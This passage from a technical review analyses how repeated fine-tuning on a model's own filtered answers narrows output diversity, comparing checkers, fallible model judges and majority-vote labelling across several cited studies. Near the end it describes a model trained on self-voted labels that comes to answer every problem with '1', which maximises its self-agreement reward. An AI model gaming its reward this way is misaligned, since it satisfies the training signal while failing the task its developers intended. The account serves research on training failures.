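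Temperature acts on one token at a time, and a strategy covers many differently worded answers, so the table is only an approximation. Suppose that 60 percent of correct answers use strategy A and begin with one of six equally likely words, while 40 percent use strategy B and all begin with a seventh word. Each of A's words then has probability 0.1, and B's word has probability 0.4. At temperature 0.7, B's word rises to 0.55 and A's six words fall to a combined 0.45. Strategy B becomes the majority because its wording is more uniform. The result also depends on where in the answer the strategy is determined, because temperature rescales the probabilities separately for each sequence of preceding tokens. Lowering the temperature reliably makes the next token more predictable, but its effect on the balance between strategies depends on how the model phrases them.

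Sampling at temperature 1 removes this cause. Havrilla and colleagues chose that setting to get as much variety as possible without too many degenerate solutions.

### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

Suppose developers draw 32 samples for every problem. A problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time yields about 29 accepted samples on average, and one that it solves 5 percent of the time yields about 1.6. The easy problem therefore has 18 times as much weight in the training set. There is also a 19 percent chance that the hard problem has no accepted samples. ReST-EM's cap of ten samples per problem would reduce the ratio to about six to one.

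Because all prompts share one set of weights, this imbalance lets approaches that work on easy problems influence the model more than approaches that only hard problems require. The imbalance would be harmless if the model fit the data exactly. Hard problems also have the smallest K, so they are the most likely to lose approaches by chance.

Ding and colleagues studied the imbalance in loops with a checker. They used four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, drew eight samples per problem at temperature 0.7 in their main experiments, and restarted training from the base model each round. Compared with the original human data for the MATH collection, the generated data had a smaller proportion of hard problems, and its solutions tended to be shorter, with lengths peaking at around 200 tokens. The generated solutions also had lower perplexity under Llama3-8B, which means their wording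 was more predictable to that model.

When the researchers drew only one or two samples per problem on GSM8K, three of the four models fell below the level they had reached by training on the human solutions. With more samples, the largest gain came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. Performance was better when the researchers supplied a human solution for each problem that had produced no correct answer, which suggests that missing hard problems were part of the reason. But the comparisons of difficulty, length and perplexity describe the whole training set, so they show a shift towards easy and predictable text but not whether answers to the same problem became more alike.

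Reinforcement learning has a related problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* considers the common practice of drawing eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise the model's chance of solving it within 256 attempts, but it can still concentrate probability on a few of the solutions. According to the paper, most updates go to such problems even in the first pass through the data.

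The same reasoning applies to the loop, where a problem can't enter the training set until the model has solved it at least once. This reasoning somewhat overstates the case, since one success in eight samples is a poor estimate of the true success rate. A problem with a true success rate of 1 percent yields at least one correct answer in eight samples about 8 percent of the time. Its pass@256 is 0.92, so training on it could still make a small difference.

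### Close fitting and shared weights

Havrilla and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on GSM8K's human solutions for either two or four epochs (passes through the training set), in a single stage without filtering or iteration. Compared with two epochs, four raised greedy accuracy from 0.36 to 0.41 but reduced the average number of different correct solutions among 96 samples per training problem from 3.7 to 2.9. On the test problems, sampled at temperature 0.7, pass@96 fell from 0.76 to 0.72.

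They attribute the trade-off to the limited variety of the dataset. A model that perfectly fits one solution per problem will reproduce that solution every time, so stopping training early preserves variety by leaving the fit incomplete. This is the K = 1 case again, and it explains why more epochs do more harm when the data contain few answers to each prompt. Havrilla and colleagues expect less overfitting in expert iteration because the model's own samples add more solutions to each problem.

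Long training can also make a model more certain than its data justify. *Weight Ensembling* illustrates this with a linear classifier, which separates two classes using a weighted sum. If the classes in the training data can be separated perfectly, further training keeps enlarging the weights and pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. The paper's experiments on language models fit this account. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for up to ten epochs on rephrased maths problems and drew 100 answers to each GSM8K test problem, by default at temperature 0.8 and excluding the least likely tokens. As training continued, the samples became less varied in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and embeddings. However, these metrics pooled correct and incorrect answers, so some of the decline may reflect the rise in accuracy.

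Incomplete fitting has a different bias. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that cross-entropy training on accepted samples minimises the KL divergence from the target to the model, KL(target ‖ model), while reinforcement learning with a penalty minimises KL(model ‖ target). Suppose the target gives two strategies shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model gives the second no probability. The first divergence is then infinite, but the second is only 0.11 nats. Cross-entropy therefore pushes a model to cover everything in its training set, even if that puts some probability on bad answers, whereas KL(model ‖ target) penalises the loss of rare strategies only lightly. This is why Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to the divergence rather than to the filtered target.

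Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, sampling proofs at temperature 1 and checking them with the Lean proof assistant. GRPO without a penalty raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 below that of the starting model. On one theorem it produced 16 identical proofs. A version of their method with a divergence closer to KL(target ‖ model) had the highest pass@256. They concede that they can't yet separate the effect of the divergence on the best attainable model from its effect on the course of training. For iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the result suggests that a single round of cross-entropy training is fairly safe for strategies that appear in the data, though it does not protect strategies that dropped out before training began.

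Shared weights add another way to lose strategies. In the ideal loop, an unreliable strategy loses share only in the first round, because after that the model never makes a mistake with it. On new problems, a model might learn which strategy to choose more easily than how to carry it out. Suppose two strategies each account for half of the attempts and succeed 90 and 60 percent of the time. If each round of training matches the model's use of each strategy to its share of the accepted samples but leaves the success rates unchanged, the odds in favour of the more reliable strategy grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. After five rounds, it accounts for 88 percent of attempts. The checker would thus favour the more reliable strategy even though it treats all correct answers equally. In this case the narrowing also raises accuracy, from 75 to about 87 percent.

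### Fine-tuning moves diversity towards that of its data

In September 2026 Skobelev and colleagues reported that ordinary fine-tuning has no inherent tendency to reduce variety. If it always did, the loop would narrow the model's outputs regardless of what the developers put in the training set. The researchers used the collision ratio, the model's collision probability divided by the data's. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as its data, and a higher ratio means that it is less varied.

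In one experiment, they fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on human responses to three large opinion surveys. They read the answer probabilities directly from the models, so sampling temperature did not affect the results. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys. On a survey of American adults, however, small training sets first raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio to 2.22 before larger ones brought it back near 1.

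A second experiment used human solutions that had passed the tests for a set of programming problems. The researchers generated 32 programs per problem and compared their structure, ignoring formatting and variable names. Before fine-tuning, the Gemma models' programs were less varied than the human ones and the Qwen models' programs were more varied, with median ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios closer to 1, reducing variety in the Qwen models and increasing it in the Gemma models.

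Their theory explains why small datasets behave less predictably. Let C(p) and C(q) be the collision probabilities of the target and the fitted model. If the researchers could repeat the training many times on fresh data, the average gap would be

E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance + squared bias + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ,

where the variance measures how much the fitted probabilities differ between repetitions and bᵢ is the average error for outcome i. The first two terms can only make the model less varied. The third can have either sign, so a small dataset can leave a model too varied or not varied enough. The loss from small samples described earlier is a special case. If a model exactly copies the frequencies of K random samples, its average error is zero and the variance is (1 − C(p))/K. This reproduces the equation with the factor 1 − 1/K.

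Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between C(q) and C(p) can't exceed the square root of KL(p ‖ q). A model that fits its data closely enough must therefore have nearly the same diversity as the data. In these experiments the data came from people, so its diversity stayed fixed however the model changed. In the loop, each model is trained on accepted samples from the previous one, so a model that fits them closely also inherits any loss of diversity in them.

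Small errors can therefore add up. If the divergence in each round is only 0.01 nats, the bound allows the chance that two correct answers share a strategy to rise by 0.1 per round. For Weng's problem that chance starts at 0.60, so the bound alone would not rule out a collapse to one strategy after four rounds, even if the model fitted its training data well in every round.

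## How much do outputs narrow when the filter checks against known answers?

In published runs with a checker, variety in wording and calculation sometimes fell from round to round and sometimes rose first. Where researchers also tracked pass@k, it mostly stayed level or rose. Wu and colleagues found the clearest fall, in one model they followed for four rounds. Havrilla and colleagues found that variety increased for two rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. The two teams used different temperatures, starting weights and training sets, which may account for much of the disagreement.

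### Four rounds from the last model's weights

Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B separately on four tasks: maths problems (GSM8K and MATH), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), and short Python programs (MBPP). Each run began with ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's reference answers, followed by up to four rounds of the loop.

In each of those rounds, the researchers drew 50 answers per problem at temperature 0.75. The sampler excluded unlikely tokens by choosing each token from the most probable candidates that together held 95 percent of the probability, up to a maximum of 50 candidates. The researchers then trained the previous round's model on the correct answers for three epochs, without reusing samples from earlier rounds.

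Accuracy improved on all four tasks, though the gains were smaller on MATH and MBPP. With greedy decoding, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8 percent after the first stage to 68.9 percent at its best, and on CommonsenseQA it rose from 73.4 to 77.8 percent. Accuracy tended to level off or fall slightly after four or five stages.

The diversity analysis covers Mistral-7B only. After each stage, Wu and colleagues drew 50 answers per problem at temperature 0.75 and measured diversity separately for correct and incorrect answers. They used distinct n-grams for wording, embedding distance for meaning and, on GSM8K, the share of distinct equations. All three measures fell over the run for both groups. The results appear as curves without printed values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

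Part of the fall in diversity among correct answers could be an artefact of their growing number, which tends to lower distinct n-gram and equation scores. But if accuracy at temperature 0.75 matched greedy accuracy, the average number of correct answers per GSM8K problem would have grown only from about 31 to 34. Incorrect answers became fewer, which should have raised their scores, yet their scores also fell. The number of answers doesn't bias embedding distance, because it is an average over pairs.

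The answers therefore probably became more alike. It is harder to tell whether the model lost strategies, because Lee and colleagues class all three kinds of metric as surface measures.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report that diversity also fell when they trained a larger model, LLaMA-2-70B, on GSM8K for five stages. That run alternated between fine-tuning on accepted samples and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also trains on rejected ones, so the fall may not be due to rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone.

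### Problems the first model could already solve

A rise in accuracy could mean the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve some of the time. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues collected the test problems that a later Mistral-7B model solved with greedy decoding and the first-stage model did not. They gave the first-stage model between 2 and 64 attempts at each of these problems, at temperature 0.75. With enough attempts, it solved nearly all of them.

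They conclude that the loop mostly improves the selection of correct answers from those the model could already produce. The result supports this explanation, known as sharpening, but the test makes such a result likely. The problems a model fails with greedy decoding include many near misses, which are the easiest for a later model to start solving. If the first-stage model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, it will usually fail on a single attempt but has a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts.

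The evidence is weakest for CommonsenseQA. Each question has five options, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right one within 64 attempts. Lucky guesses are much less likely in GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, although a maths solution can still reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

The test also measures only gains. A later model might have lost the ability to solve other problems that the first-stage model could solve in 64 attempts, and detecting those losses would require sampling the later model just as heavily. The experiment therefore shows where the new successes came from, but not whether the total number of solvable problems grew or shrank.

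### Harder problems of an unfamiliar kind

Wu and colleagues also tested the GSM8K-trained Mistral models on MATH's algebra problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy on these problems fell as the rounds went on. The researchers also tracked the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels,

(A₁ − A₅) / A₁,

where A₁ and A₅ are the accuracies on levels 1 and 5. If a model solves 40 percent of the easiest problems and 8 percent of the hardest, the gap is 0.8. This gap widened, which means that performance on the hardest problems got worse relative to performance on the easiest.

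Wu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the loss of variety may be the bottleneck. This is reasonable because a model with fewer approaches has fewer alternatives when its usual one doesn't suit a problem, but two other results make it less convincing.

*Beyond Human Data* compared restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the last model. Performance on the training task was similar, but the restarted models did much better on held-out tasks. Repeatedly training the same weights on school word problems could therefore have harmed algebra performance regardless of any change in answer diversity. In Wu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter run, accuracy on MATH rose while diversity on GSM8K fell. They conjecture that larger models generalise better during the loop, but the run also used DPO and updated only a small set of added weights, so size may not be the reason.

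### Restarting from base

Havrilla and colleagues used a loop that differed in almost every respect that might affect diversity. They sampled at temperature 1.0, removed duplicates, kept the accepted samples from earlier rounds and restarted training from the base model. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

In one set of runs, a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's human solutions supplied the first samples. The loop reached its best greedy accuracy after two rounds. Its pass@96, measured at temperature 0.7, was also higher than that of either model trained on the human solutions alone:

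| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Greedy accuracy | pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, two epochs | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Human solutions, four epochs | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Two rounds of the loop | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The 13-billion-parameter model reached a greedy accuracy of 0.53 and a pass@96 of 0.88, compared with 0.48 and 0.84 after four epochs of training on human solutions.

Fine-tuning on human solutions for four epochs instead of two raised accuracy but lowered pass@96. The loop raised both, which Havrilla and colleagues attribute to its more varied training data. Its pass@96 was eight points higher than that of the four-epoch model, but only four points higher than that of the two-epoch model. They conclude that the loop finds few solutions that a lightly fine-tuned model can't.

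Variety lost before sampling begins may be hard to recover. Havrilla and colleagues also applied the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO to both fine-tuned models. Pass@96 reached 0.80 from the two-epoch model and 0.77 from the four-epoch model, although the final greedy accuracies were within a point of each other.

The round-by-round diversity curves for GSM8K come from another set of runs, which used no human solutions for fine-tuning. With two worked examples in its prompt, the initial model answered 5 percent of GSM8K problems correctly at 7 billion parameters and 3 percent at 13 billion. After five rounds, accuracy had reached 31 and 40 percent. On SVAMP, another set of maths word problems, accuracy rose from 6 to 58 percent for the smaller model and from 5 to 69 percent for the larger. Pass@96 rose for both model sizes on both datasets, most sharply for the larger model on GSM8K,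 from 0.27 to 0.83.

Havrilla and colleagues measured diversity in two ways. Exact diversity treats two solutions as different if their text differs at all, while trace diversity compares only the sequence of intermediate calculations. Both increased over the first two rounds. Trace diversity then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly, but the larger model's exact diversity kept rising. After four rounds, every solution it wrote seemed to be worded differently, although its trace diversity had peaked two rounds earlier.

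Diversity increased at first because a model that solves one problem in twenty often fails to produce a coherent solution at all, and as it improves, it can carry out more of the approaches it knows. Havrilla and colleagues note that diversity and accuracy rose most in the same rounds. They interpret the later rounds, when accuracy rose slightly and diversity fell, as the start of overfitting. Wu and colleagues took their first measurement after Mistral-7B had already learned from the reference answers, so they would have missed a similar early increase.

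*Beyond Human Data* also describes a loop that restarts from the base model each round. Its PaLM 2 models improved in pass@k and in majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer among many samples. The gains diminished after a couple of rounds, and the paper suggests the models overfitted to the small training sets of 7,500 competition maths problems and 2,342 programming problems. Like any pass@k result, this one doesn't show whether the models kept all their strategies.

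### Following the format of the answers

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell which part of a model's earlier training its answers drew on. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and up to three large sets of worked solutions. One set consists of Python functions with a distinctive name, another of code between special tags, and the third of ordinary prose, so a program can sort each new answer by format without a judge.

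They first trained these models further on GSM8K problems with PPO, using a checker for the reward. A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to Python functions within one pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose most during the switch, while its pass@64, measured at temperature 0.7, slipped towards the end of training. In one run, a format that initially made up 28 percent of the outputs displaced the majority format, which made up 62 percent.

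Iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning had a much weaker effect. In each round, Zhao and colleagues drew 64 answers per training problem, removed duplicates and wrong answers, and fine-tuned the original weights for two epochs. The 150-million-parameter models shifted only modestly towards Python functions after three rounds, and the 1-billion-parameter models shifted slightly towards prose and the tagged code after two.

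They suggest that restarting from the base model kept the formats mixed. This would fit the theory, but they didn't test a loop that continued from the last model. The loop also learned less than PPO. In a comparison that used only general mathematical text and the Python-function solutions, PPO reached about 60 percent on GSM8K, while three rounds of the loop stayed below 45 percent. The format switch under PPO coincided with its largest gain in accuracy, so a loop that gains less accuracy might switch less for that reason alone.

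Format is also a coarse measure of diversity, because two Python functions can solve Weng's problem by different strategies, and a prose answer can use the same strategy as either. The shares pool answers over the whole test set, so answers to individual problems could become less varied without changing the shares.

### One accepted sample per problem

In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of training data fixed so that any improvement would come from repetition and not from a growing dataset. They used instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In each round they drew ten answers per training problem at temperature 0.8 and kept at most one correct answer per problem, up to a total of 2,000 for GSM8K and 1,000 for CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. They then trained the previous round's model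 for one epoch on only the new samples.

For evaluation at temperature 0.7, they used 500 GSM8K test problems and 140 from CodeContests:

| Model and task | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | pass@1 | 41.9 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| 2B, GSM8K | pass@20 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| 9B, GSM8K | pass@1 | 66.4 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | – |
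| 9B, GSM8K | pass@20 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.2 | – |
| 2B, CodeContests | pass@50 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| 9B, CodeContests | pass@50 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 17.8 | 18.5 | – |

All values are percentages. At the end of its CodeContests run, the smaller model solves 11 problems, down from 13, but this drop is too small to interpret.

On GSM8K, the smaller model gained about five points of accuracy between the first and fourth rounds, but the number of problems it solved within 20 attempts rose only from 415 to 416. Its rough success rate on solvable problems, calculated by dividing pass@1 by pass@20, was 55 percent at the start, 63 percent after one round and 69 percent after four. Nearly all the improvement after the first round therefore came from greater reliability on solvable problems, as in Wu and colleagues' test. Some of the first round's jump may have come from the model learning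 the reference format, which an answer had to match to count as correct.

Costello and colleagues interpret these figures in two ways. In their introduction, they say the stable results over many attempts indicate that the model maintains diversity. Later they say that rising pass@1 with stable pass@k suggests a form of mode collapse, in which the model tends to produce confident solutions rather than varied ones. The figures fit both interpretations because pass@20 doesn't measure how many different strategies the model uses.

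With one accepted sample per problem, the drift calculation predicts a total loss of variety in the first round, which would make pass@20 equal to pass@1 on the training problems. The real models stayed far from this limit, at least on test problems. This may be partly because one epoch on 2,000 examples does not fit the models closely to the data.

In single-round experiments, Costello and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model on its own answers, with and without filtering. Pass@20 on GSM8K fell from 76.0 to 71.6 percent after training on 2,000 unfiltered samples, but rose to 83.0 percent after training on 2,000 correct ones. In this setting, discarding wrong answers increased the number of problems the model could solve in 20 attempts.

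The other comparison was between training on 6,000 of the model's own correct answers and training on 6,000 human solutions. Training on the model's own answers gave a higher pass@1 (51.6 against 44.0 percent) but a lower pass@20 (81.0 against 85.6 percent). The pass@20 gap is 23 problems out of 500 in a single comparison, so its exact size is uncertain. Sharpening would produce a gap in this direction, because a model's own answers mostly reinforce what it already does, while human solutions can introduce approaches it seldom tries.

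Costello and colleagues also tried a looser filter on CodeContests that accepted programs passing at least one test. After one round, pass@50 was 8.6 percent, compared with 7.1 percent under the strict filter, while pass@1 was slightly lower. They describe this as increased diversity, but the pass@50 gain is again two problems, and a program that fails some of its tests is not another correct strategy.

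### Why the results differ

The filter was a checker in every study. The other details varied:

| Study | Models and tasks | Rounds of the loop | Samples per problem and temperature | Weights at the start of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mistral-7B; maths, general knowledge, code | 4, after fine-tuning on reference answers | 50 at 0.75 | Last model | Variety in wording, meaning and equations fell |
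| Havrilla and colleagues, with human solutions first | Llama 2 7B and 13B; GSM8K | 2 | 96 at 1.0 | Base | pass@96 rose |
| Havrilla and colleagues, without human solutions | Llama 2 7B and 13B; GSM8K and SVAMP | Up to 5 | 96 at 1.0 | Base | Text and calculation variety rose for two rounds; calculation variety then levelled off or slipped |
| *Beyond Human Data* | PaLM 2; maths and code | A few | 32 or 64 at 0.7 | Base | pass@k rose |
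| Zhao and colleagues | 150M and 1B models; GSM8K | 3 and 2 | 64; evaluation at 0.7 | Base | Slight shift towards one format |
| Costello and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; GSM8K and code | 4 and 3 | 10 at 0.8 | Last model | pass@20 and pass@50 rose at first, then stayed roughly level |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies used different metrics. Wu and colleagues measured how much the answers differed, while Costello and colleagues counted the problems a model could solve, so the same model could have produced both results. Havrilla and colleagues measured trace diversity, which is closer to Wu and colleagues' equation metric, and these two sets of results do conflict, at least for the first two rounds.

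None of these experiments changed one design choice at a time while measuring output diversity. *Beyond Human Data* comes closest by comparing restarting with continuing, but it compared them on accuracy and transfer. Any explanation of the remaining differences is therefore an inference.

The most important difference is probably the initial model. Havrilla and colleagues began measuring diversity with a model that could barely do the task, while Wu and colleagues began after fine-tuning. If diversity first grows with competence and then declines as training reinforces the favoured answers, the two teams may have observed different stages of the same process. Consistent with this, trace diversity stopped rising or fell slightly in the later rounds of Havrilla and colleagues' runs.

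Sampling temperature could also have contributed. In the simplified model of temperature described earlier, four rounds at 0.75 have the same effect as sampling the initial model once at about 0.32. Wu and colleagues also excluded unlikely tokens, which would add to this effect. Havrilla and colleagues sampled at 1.0, which has no such effect. But *Beyond Human Data* reports that pass@k rose with samples drawn at 0.7, so a low temperature doesn't necessarily reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

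The amount of training varied widely. If 60 percent of Wu and colleagues' samples on GSM8K were correct, each round produced about 225,000 accepted samples, or 675,000 training examples over three epochs. Costello and colleagues used 2,000 per round. Both teams started each round from the previous round's model, so the lighter training may be one reason the Gemma models could still solve as many problems after four rounds. Heavy training alone does not explain a fall in variety, however, because Havrilla and colleagues also trained on large sets of accepted samples. They restarted from the base model and kept the samples from earlier rounds, and either choice could have slowed the narrowing.

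Removing duplicates seems a less likely explanation. It reduces the weight of solutions that the model repeats word for word, which could matter a lot when the model repeats itself often. But by the fourth round, Havrilla and colleagues' larger model almost never wrote the same text twice, so there was little to remove. Differently worded versions of the same calculation would all have stayed in the training set.

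## What changes when the filter is a fallible judge?

A judge sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, and the loop can repeat the same errors every round. In one set of experiments on school maths, a model that filtered its own answers became more accurate on average but solved fewer problems when it had many attempts at each. This loss did not occur when the filter checked answers against known solutions. On open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer, training moves the model towards whatever the judge scores highly.

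### What one round of judging adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure a judge by how much accuracy its filtering adds. For a model f and a judge g, they define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f),

where J is average accuracy. The gap describes the accepted samples, before any training on them.

Song and colleagues also use Weng's problem as their example. A model writes five answers, three of them right. The judge accepts two right answers, which both convert 50 minutes to a fraction of an hour, and a wrong one that adds an invented $2 bonus. It rejects the other wrong answer and the third right one, the only solution that works by the minute. Accuracy rises from 3/5 to 2/3, a gap of 6.7 points. The gap measures only accuracy, so it doesn't reflect the loss of the per-minute strategy from the training set.

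For a single prompt, the gap between the accuracy of accepted answers and the accuracy of all answers equals the covariance between acceptance and correctness, divided by the share of answers accepted. The gap is zero when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. It is also zero when the model's answers are all right or all wrong, so a gap near zero can mean that the model reliably solves the problem or that it has converged on a wrong answer.

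Song and colleagues ran single-round tests on pre-trained models without further tuning. They sampled 128 answers per problem at temperature 0.7, excluding the least likely tokens, and had each model grade its own answers. Qwen-1.5-7B answered 53.2 percent of GSM8K attempts correctly, and filtering by its own yes-or-no grades added 4.1 points. The 0.5-billion-parameter version gained nothing. On trivia questions, the gain was below one point for every model, probably because recognising the right fact takes the same knowledge as producing it.

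Larger judges did better. Filtering Qwen-2-7B's GSM8K answers by a score from 1 to 10 raised accuracy by 2.0 points when the model scored its own answers and by 5.3 points when the 72-billion-parameter version scored them. Filtering with a 0.5-billion-parameter judge lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

### Several rounds of self-judging

Song and colleagues then ran the loop on GSM8K using Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each round, the current model gave each of its own samples a yes-or-no verdict, and the researchers fine-tuned on the samples it accepted. Their algorithm doesn't specify whether each round starts from the previous model's weights or the original ones.

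The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four model sizes. In the first round, the two smaller models gained more accuracy than the gap predicted, because training also taught them the required answer format.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured pass@k for k up to 128. With each round, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, and the same pattern appeared on MATH. The model became more reliable on some problems but stopped solving others that it had previously solved once in many attempts.

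To find out why pass@k fell at large k under self-judging, Song and colleagues repeated the GSM8K run with two fixed filters. Pass@k did not fall at large k when the filter used known answers, but it fell much as before when Qwen-1.5-72B was the judge. They conclude that the model concentrates on wrong answers that the judge marks as correct.

### How the errors build up

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose fine-tuning reproduces the accepted samples exactly, and the judge accepts answers of type i with a fixed probability aᵢ. If their initial share is pᵢ, their share after t rounds is proportional to

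pᵢ · aᵢ^t.

With a perfect checker, every aᵢ is 1 or 0, so nothing changes after the first round. With a judge, any difference in acceptance rates compounds. Consider a hard problem on which the model usually makes the same plausible mistake:

| Type of answer | Chance of acceptance | Initial share | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
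| Common wrong answer | 80% | 60% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| Other wrong answers | 20% | 38% | 14% | 4% | 1% |

In the first round, the judge rejects most of the other mistakes but accepts the common one, which makes up 85 percent of the accepted samples. Training on these samples causes the model to make that mistake more often. In the second round, the judge receives more copies of the mistake and accepts them at the same high rate, while rejecting most of the few correct answers. After three rounds, the chance of solving this problem within 128 attempts has fallen from 92 to 20 percent.

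Limited sampling can make the loss more abrupt. If the developers draw 128 answers in the first round, there is a 46 percent chance that none is both correct and accepted, which would leave the correct answer out of the training set.

Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose a second, easier problem starts with 70 percent correct answers, and the judge accepts 90 percent of those and 40 percent of the wrong ones. After three rounds, 96 percent of the answers to this problem are correct. Across the two problems, pass@1 rises from 36 to 48 percent while pass@128 falls from 96 to 60 percent. Song and colleagues' result shows the same pattern, although the fall is exaggerated here because half of the problems are the hard kind.

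The formula also applies to two correct strategies. If a judge accepts 90 percent of the solutions that use the first strategy and 60 percent of those that use the second, the odds of the model using the first rather than the second grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. Under a checker, a difference in reliability had the same effect, but the shift raised accuracy. When both strategies are always right, the narrowing brings no benefit and does not show up in pass@k.

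### How strong is the evidence against the judge?

The comparison of filters is good evidence that judging errors caused the fall in pass@k, since pass@k did not fall when known answers replaced the judge. However, the comparison covers only one model on one task. The MATH experiment reproduced the fall under self-judging but did not test the other two filters.

Replacing the judge with known answers removes both false acceptances and false rejections, so we can't tell from the comparison which did more damage. Song and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to false acceptances, but they also suggest that the model may fail to recognise rare correct answers. Correcting only the judge's false acceptances, or only its false rejections, would help to separate the two effects.

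Some of the lost successes may have been right answers reached by faulty reasoning. The judge's instructions were to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, but to base its verdict on the final answer alone. A judge that didn't fully follow the second instruction would reject some of these answers, whereas a comparison with the known answer would accept them. Pass@128 could then fall even if no sound solutions were lost.

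Wu and colleagues found that correct answers became more alike even with a checker, so a steady pass@k under known answers doesn't mean that the model kept its variety. Pass@k can also fall for reasons other than false acceptances, since Kruszewski and colleagues saw it fall in reinforcement learning with a proof checker.

### Labelling by majority vote

A model can also supply its own labels without grading individual answers. Developers sample many answers to a problem, take the most common final answer as correct, and reward or keep the answers that agree with it. Suppose that 12 of 32 samples give the same wrong number, 10 give the right one, and the other 10 give various other answers. This method rejects all 10 correct answers.

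If developers used this vote as a filter and fine-tuning were exact, one round would leave a single final answer to each problem, so pass@k on the training problems would equal pass@1 for every k. The correct strategies would keep their proportions if the vote were right, as they do with a checker, but would all disappear in that round if it were wrong.

The recent experiments mostly use reinforcement learning, which moves towards this limit in smaller steps. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a majority-vote method called TTRL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without the answers. On those problems, pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 16.7 percent, while pass@16 fell from 32.4 to 16.7 percent. Because the two scores had become equal, the model solved five problems every time and never solved the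 other 25. Qwen3-8B-Base reached the same limit, solving six problems every time and none of the others.

The losses extended to problems outside the training set. On AIME 2025, the smaller model's pass@16 fell from 30.0 to 18.5 percent after the same training. Zhou and colleagues' main table covers two models, three training sets and five benchmarks, one of which is multiple choice, so repeated guessing can raise its pass@16. In the 24 combinations that exclude that benchmark, pass@1 rose in 22 and pass@16 fell in 18. The clearest exception was the larger model trained on MATH-500, whose pass@16 rose on all four remaining benchmarks.

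Majority voting is most likely to pick a wrong answer on the questions where minority answers matter most. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), the chance that the winning answer was right fell almost linearly as its number of votes fell, although a correct answer was often still among the others.

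GRPO, the algorithm that Zhou and colleagues used, makes weak votes especially influential. It subtracts the prompt's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction f of the answers agrees with the vote, each of those answers gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f), which is 0.5 when 80 percent agree and 2 when only 20 percent do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) identifies this amplification and addresses it by giving no positive reward when the vote is too close.

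Drawing more samples makes the vote less noisy, but it doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025 and almost none of the voted labels were right. The share of answers agreeing with the vote still approached 100 percent, while accuracy fell to zero.

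With enough training, voting can also erase the differences between a model's answers to different prompts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on 17,398 competition problems, sampling 32 answers per problem at temperature 1.0. Accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as with real labels for the first 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with the number 1, surrounded by random words.

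This is an optimal solution to the task the model was given, because a model that gives the same answer to everything always agrees with itself. Metrics such as distinct n-grams and token entropy can be misleading here, because the random words would score well on both even though the final answers had no variety.

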